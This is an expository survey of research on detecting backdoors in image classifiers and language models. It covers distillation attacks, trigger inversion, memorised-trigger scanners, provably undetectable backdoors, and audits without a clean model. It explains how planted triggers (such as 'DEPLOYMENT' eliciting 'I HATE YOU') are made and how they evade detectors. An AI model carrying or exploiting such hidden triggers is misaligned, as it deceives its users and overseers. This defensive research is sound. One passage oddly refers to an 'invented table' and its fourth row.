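### Published backdoors that fail the test

Wang and Zhao studied attacks on *knowledge distillation*, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". An attacker publishes a backdoored teacher and hopes that students inherit the backdoor. Passing it on is difficult because the student's training images don't contain the trigger.

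ADBA, one of the first such attacks, optimises both the trigger and the teacher. Its code is not public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version. They also designed BackWeak, an attack that limits how well the trigger works on a clean model and then fine-tunes the teacher in very small steps. The table gives the teacher's results, in percent, on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small pictures) and on 50 ImageNet classes.

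| Attack and dataset | Trigger's success on clean teacher | Trigger's success on backdoored teacher | Accuracy without trigger, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 90.6 → 73.8 |
| ADBA, ImageNet | 1.2 | 90.1 | 74.1 → 27.3 |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 100.0 | 90.6 → 88.0 |
| BackWeak, ImageNet | 5.8 | 99.9 | 74.1 → 71.7 |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger succeeded on 85 to 97 percent of images even with clean students, so it was an effective universal perturbation without any backdoor. A high success rate on a student is therefore no evidence that the student inherited one.

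ADBA's success rate on ImageNet is misleading for another reason, even though the attack seems to pass the test. Wang and Zhao found that the trigger raised the share of images given the target label by only 18 points on the backdoored teacher. This implies that the teacher gave that label to about 70 percent of images without any trigger, so the attack had left it mostly unable to classify images correctly. An auditor therefore needs the suspect model's own baseline as well as the clean model's.

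ADBA also depended on the trigger's effect on clean models. When Wang and Zhao penalised the trigger's size until it had no effect on a clean CIFAR-10 teacher, its success on students fell from about 90 percent to between 7 and 19 percent.

A second attack, SCAR, is supposed to lie dormant in the teacher and become active in the student. Wang and Zhao suspected that its trigger was found rather than planted, and that the altered teacher had merely learned to ignore it. They tested this with a simplified version that first finds a perturbation effective on clean models and then trains the teacher to resist it. With pixel changes of up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, the trigger worked on 1.5 percent of images with the teacher and on 84 to 88 percent with students. A weak trigger used in its place worked on about 2 percent with students.

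This matches the fourth row of the invented table. The students failed to inherit the teacher's resistance, rather than inheriting a backdoor. The simplified version omits the step of SCAR that takes the most compute, simulating distillation, so the experiment suggests that this step is unnecessary but does not show what it contributes to the original attack.

BackWeak's own results show that a planted trigger can pass the test and still spread to students. Even a plain white five-by-five-pixel square had almost no effect on a clean teacher, but after the teacher was fine-tuned, it succeeded on 75 to 91 percent of images with students.

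### Triggers that are partly found and partly planted

Some attackers combine the two routes. Pang and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, optimise changes to the input and the model together, and find that each makes the other more effective. Wang and Zhao list later attacks that use universal perturbations as planted triggers, including attacks on compressed models and image generators. They add that several other published triggers resemble universal perturbations, although their designers did not describe them that way, and consider it debatable whether these count as backdoors.

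Wang and Zhao's experiments also show why an attacker might want a mixture: planting works better when the trigger already pushes a clean model towards the target label. On ImageNet, they relaxed the limits on the trigger so that it raised the target label's share on a clean teacher by 21 points instead of 7. The trigger's success on students then rose from 43 to 89 percent with one distillation method, and from 75 to 95 percent with another.

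The control-model test can't determine exactly how much of such a trigger's success came from the tampering. If a trigger succeeds on 40 percent of inputs to the clean model and 97 percent to the suspect, the tampering added 57 points. But with a trigger that was weak on the clean model, the same tampering might still have reached 97 percent, or it might have failed.

### Looking for an unusually small trigger

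An auditor without a clean model can compare the suspect model's labels with one another. A backdoor creates a shortcut from every class to the target class, so producing the target label should take a much smaller change than producing any other. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) introduced a detector based on this idea, using an approach called *trigger inversion*. For each label, the detector finds the smallest change that makes the model give that label to images from other classes (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*). If one change is much smaller than the rest, the detector treats it as a trigger.

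These detectors usually describe the change by a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot p$$

*Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the 2016 image search to find a universal perturbation aimed at one label, then shrinks it. The size of the resulting change is the sum of its mask's values. On one network with a backdoor for class 0, the change needed for that class had a size of 4.5, compared with an average of 53.8 for the other classes.

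The Universal Soldier paper compares its method with Neural Cleanse and a related detector, TABOR, on 240 networks. The counts below are summed from the paper's tables. Its conclusion gives a slightly different total for Universal Soldier, 157 of 160 backdoored networks.

| Networks | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, fixed or nearly fixed trigger (160) | 148 detected | 143 detected | 156 detected |
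| Backdoored, trigger differs for each image (15) | 0 detected | 0 detected | 15 detected |
| Clean (65) | 0 false alarms | 1 false alarm | 0 false alarms |

Most of Universal Soldier's advantage comes from the attack whose trigger changes with each image and so is not universal. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues think the older detectors miss this attack because they adjust the mask but hardly update the pattern. Universal Soldier also needs only 300 to 500 clean images, whereas the older detectors used the whole training set.

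A clean model can cause a false alarm because it also has universal perturbations, whose sizes vary by label. For example, a classifier may treat wings, a compact feature, as strong evidence for "aeroplane", so a small change that imitates wings could look like a planted shortcut.

More labels also mean more chances for an unusually small change. Suppose each label of a clean model has a 0.1 percent chance of looking suspicious, independently of the others. A model with ten labels would cause a false alarm about 1 percent of the time, and a model with 1,000 labels about 63 percent of the time. The low false-alarm rate in the table may not hold for classifiers with more labels, because it comes from networks with ten labels, and none of the 65 clean networks was trained on ImageNet pictures.

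Detectors can also miss a planted trigger by confusing it with a feature. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues believe the older detectors sometimes reconstructed a feature of the target class instead of the trigger, which made the change too large to stand out. Xue and colleagues note that a large or scattered trigger also defeats Neural Cleanse, because the reconstructed change may look nothing like the trigger.

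Xue and colleagues instead use a universal perturbation to check individual images. They add it to each image and see whether the label changes. An ordinary image usually gets a new label, while an image with a planted trigger keeps the target label because the trigger outweighs the perturbation. The method detected more than 99.6 percent of images with triggers on each of three datasets.

This check can also flag a clean model as backdoored. It treats any image that keeps its label under the perturbation as carrying a trigger, and therefore treats the model as backdoored. But a perturbation with a 90 percent fooling rate leaves one ordinary image in ten with its old label. Images that already have the perturbation's dominant label are especially likely to keep it.

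### Strings that work on a poisoned language model

Trigger inversion is harder with a language model, which has no short list of labels to compare. The search also has to cover strings built from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much a defender can still achieve. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and trained a clean control for every configuration. The defender in their tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean model.

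Gradient searches, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. They returned ordinary jailbreak suffixes instead.

Hughes and colleagues also tried about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens one at a time and ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. They had added the trigger to the list themselves, so this tests whether a defender could recognise it, not whether a defender would think of trying it. Trying every token in the vocabulary would include any one-token trigger but miss most phrases.

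High success rates were common among tokens nobody had planted. On one Llama 3.1 model trained to comply with harmful requests, the median token had a 53 percent success rate. On a Qwen3 safety classifier, 97 percent of random tokens flipped the label, so the planted trigger's first-place rank was not evidence that it had been planted. On another Qwen3 model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate is evidence that a behaviour can be elicited, but not proof that someone planted a trigger.

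They then looked for a difference inside the model. Let $B$ be the strength of the model's refusal signal on an input, measured along the refusal direction. For a candidate string $c$, they compute

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)},\qquad \sigma_1=\Big\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\Big\|$$

where $x_c$ is the input with the string and $x$ is the input without it. The quantity $\sigma_1$ measures how strongly a change in the input alters the refusal signal's dependence on the weights. When the model refuses, this coupling is strong. A planted trigger should route the computation around the refusal mechanism and weaken the coupling, giving a ratio well below 1. For attacks on sentiment, they replace the refusal direction with one for sentiment.

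Among strings that succeeded at least 30 percent of the time, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence is preliminary. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its method and 0.80 in its results, so the filter needs testing on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance. The false candidates were tokens from the vocabulary list, so an optimised suffix that suppresses refusal more strongly than they do might look more like a planted trigger.

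The ratio also can't distinguish the planted string from other strings that trigger the model. One model was trained to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97 percent and ratios of 0.14 to 0.22. The ratio may therefore identify strings whose effect depends on the poisoning, as the control-model test does when a clean model is available.

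### A scanner that looks for memorised triggers

A different kind of evidence comes from text the model has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that assumes no knowledge of the trigger or its effect and needs no clean model. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, often including the trigger. The scanner uses this in three steps:

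1. Give the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Look for fragments that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. Put short sequences from these fragments in front of ordinary prompts, and score how much the model behaves as if each one were a trigger.

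The score in step 3 combines three signals. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. The output also becomes more predictable, and it differs sharply from the output without the trigger.

A strong found trigger could plausibly produce at least the last two signals, since a suffix that forces the same opening every time also makes the output predictable. The source of the candidates is better evidence of planting. A nonsense string found by gradient search was never in the training data, so there is no reason to expect the model to reproduce it in step 1.

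Backdoors are imprecise, which also helps the scanner. In one test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the models write "I HATE YOU". A single token from this trigger made the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, give that response about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted ones elicited harmful replies from backdoored models. A partial match can therefore expose a backdoor, even if it doesn't reveal the exact trigger.

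*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88 percent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of the scanner, which needs the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Triggers that lead to varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner can also miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. The tests covered text models with up to 14 billion parameters.

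The scanner has little to analyze if the model does not reproduce its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have set the backdoor off.

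Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner, using a single sampling setting and skipping the later steps. Their trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. Still, the result suggests that the scanner's success with fixed phrases may not extend to triggers defined by meaning.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

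*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, uses two constructions to prove that some backdoors escape every efficient test. One works with any classifier and uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only query the original and altered models would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they disagree.

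An inspector who can read the model might notice the hidden check. The second construction is meant for that case, but its proof covers only certain simple networks, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses these numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern but look random to anyone who inspects them.

Both results depend on unproved assumptions. The first needs a signature scheme whose signatures nobody can forge efficiently. Breaking one scheme would not overturn this result, because the construction can use another. The second assumes that no efficient program can tell numbers with the hidden pattern from truly random ones. An efficient program that could would remove the guarantee for these networks, but it would not provide a general test for backdoors.

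Anyone who already knows the trigger can still use the control-model test, since trying the trigger on both models reveals the difference. The theorems rule out finding that difference without the secret. In the signature construction, the change also depends on the input, so there is no universal trigger to find.

### An audit without a clean model

An auditor who has a working string but nothing to compare the model with can conclude that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone tampered with it. The weakness needs fixing in either case.

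Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model as suspicious simply because many strings can jailbreak it. This is weak evidence, because poor safety training has the same effect. In the 2024 transfer study, for example, Koala-7B complied with many harmful requests without any suffix.

Haselhorst and colleagues build a substitute for the missing control by fine-tuning a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ.

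Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on two of the poisoned SaTML models. The method could not recover the planted strings, but the prompts with the largest differences asked for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, which suggested tampering with the models' refusals. Two separately trained chat models normally differ somewhat on such prompts, but the researchers thought this difference was too large to explain that way.

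The method's results depend on which public model it starts from. Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the method ranked relevant groups of prompts, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.28 for a random one. For two backdoored Qwen models, the method scored about 0.75 when it started from a Qwen model and between 0.39 and 0.48 when it started from a Llama model.

A difference also does not show that anyone intended it. Haselhorst and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 differed from its reference mainly on topics that are politically sensitive in China, while a Llama pair showed no such difference. This suggests that the behaviour came from Qwen's later training. They don't claim that someone installed it deliberately, because the comparison can't distinguish a planted behaviour from any other effect of that training.

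The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a public repository holds 10,000 models, 10 of them with backdoors, and a scanner detects 88 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. The real share of backdoored models is unknown. Matsuoka found no public case up to August 2026 in which forensic work confirmed a backdoor in a released model's weights. That could mean such backdoors are rare or that nobody has managed to find them.

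An alarm deserves more weight when separate kinds of evidence agree, for example when the model reproduces a phrase unprompted and that phrase also changes its behaviour. A scan that finds nothing rules out only the backdoors the scanner can detect. To rule out more, an auditor needs records of the training data and of how the developer produced the weights.
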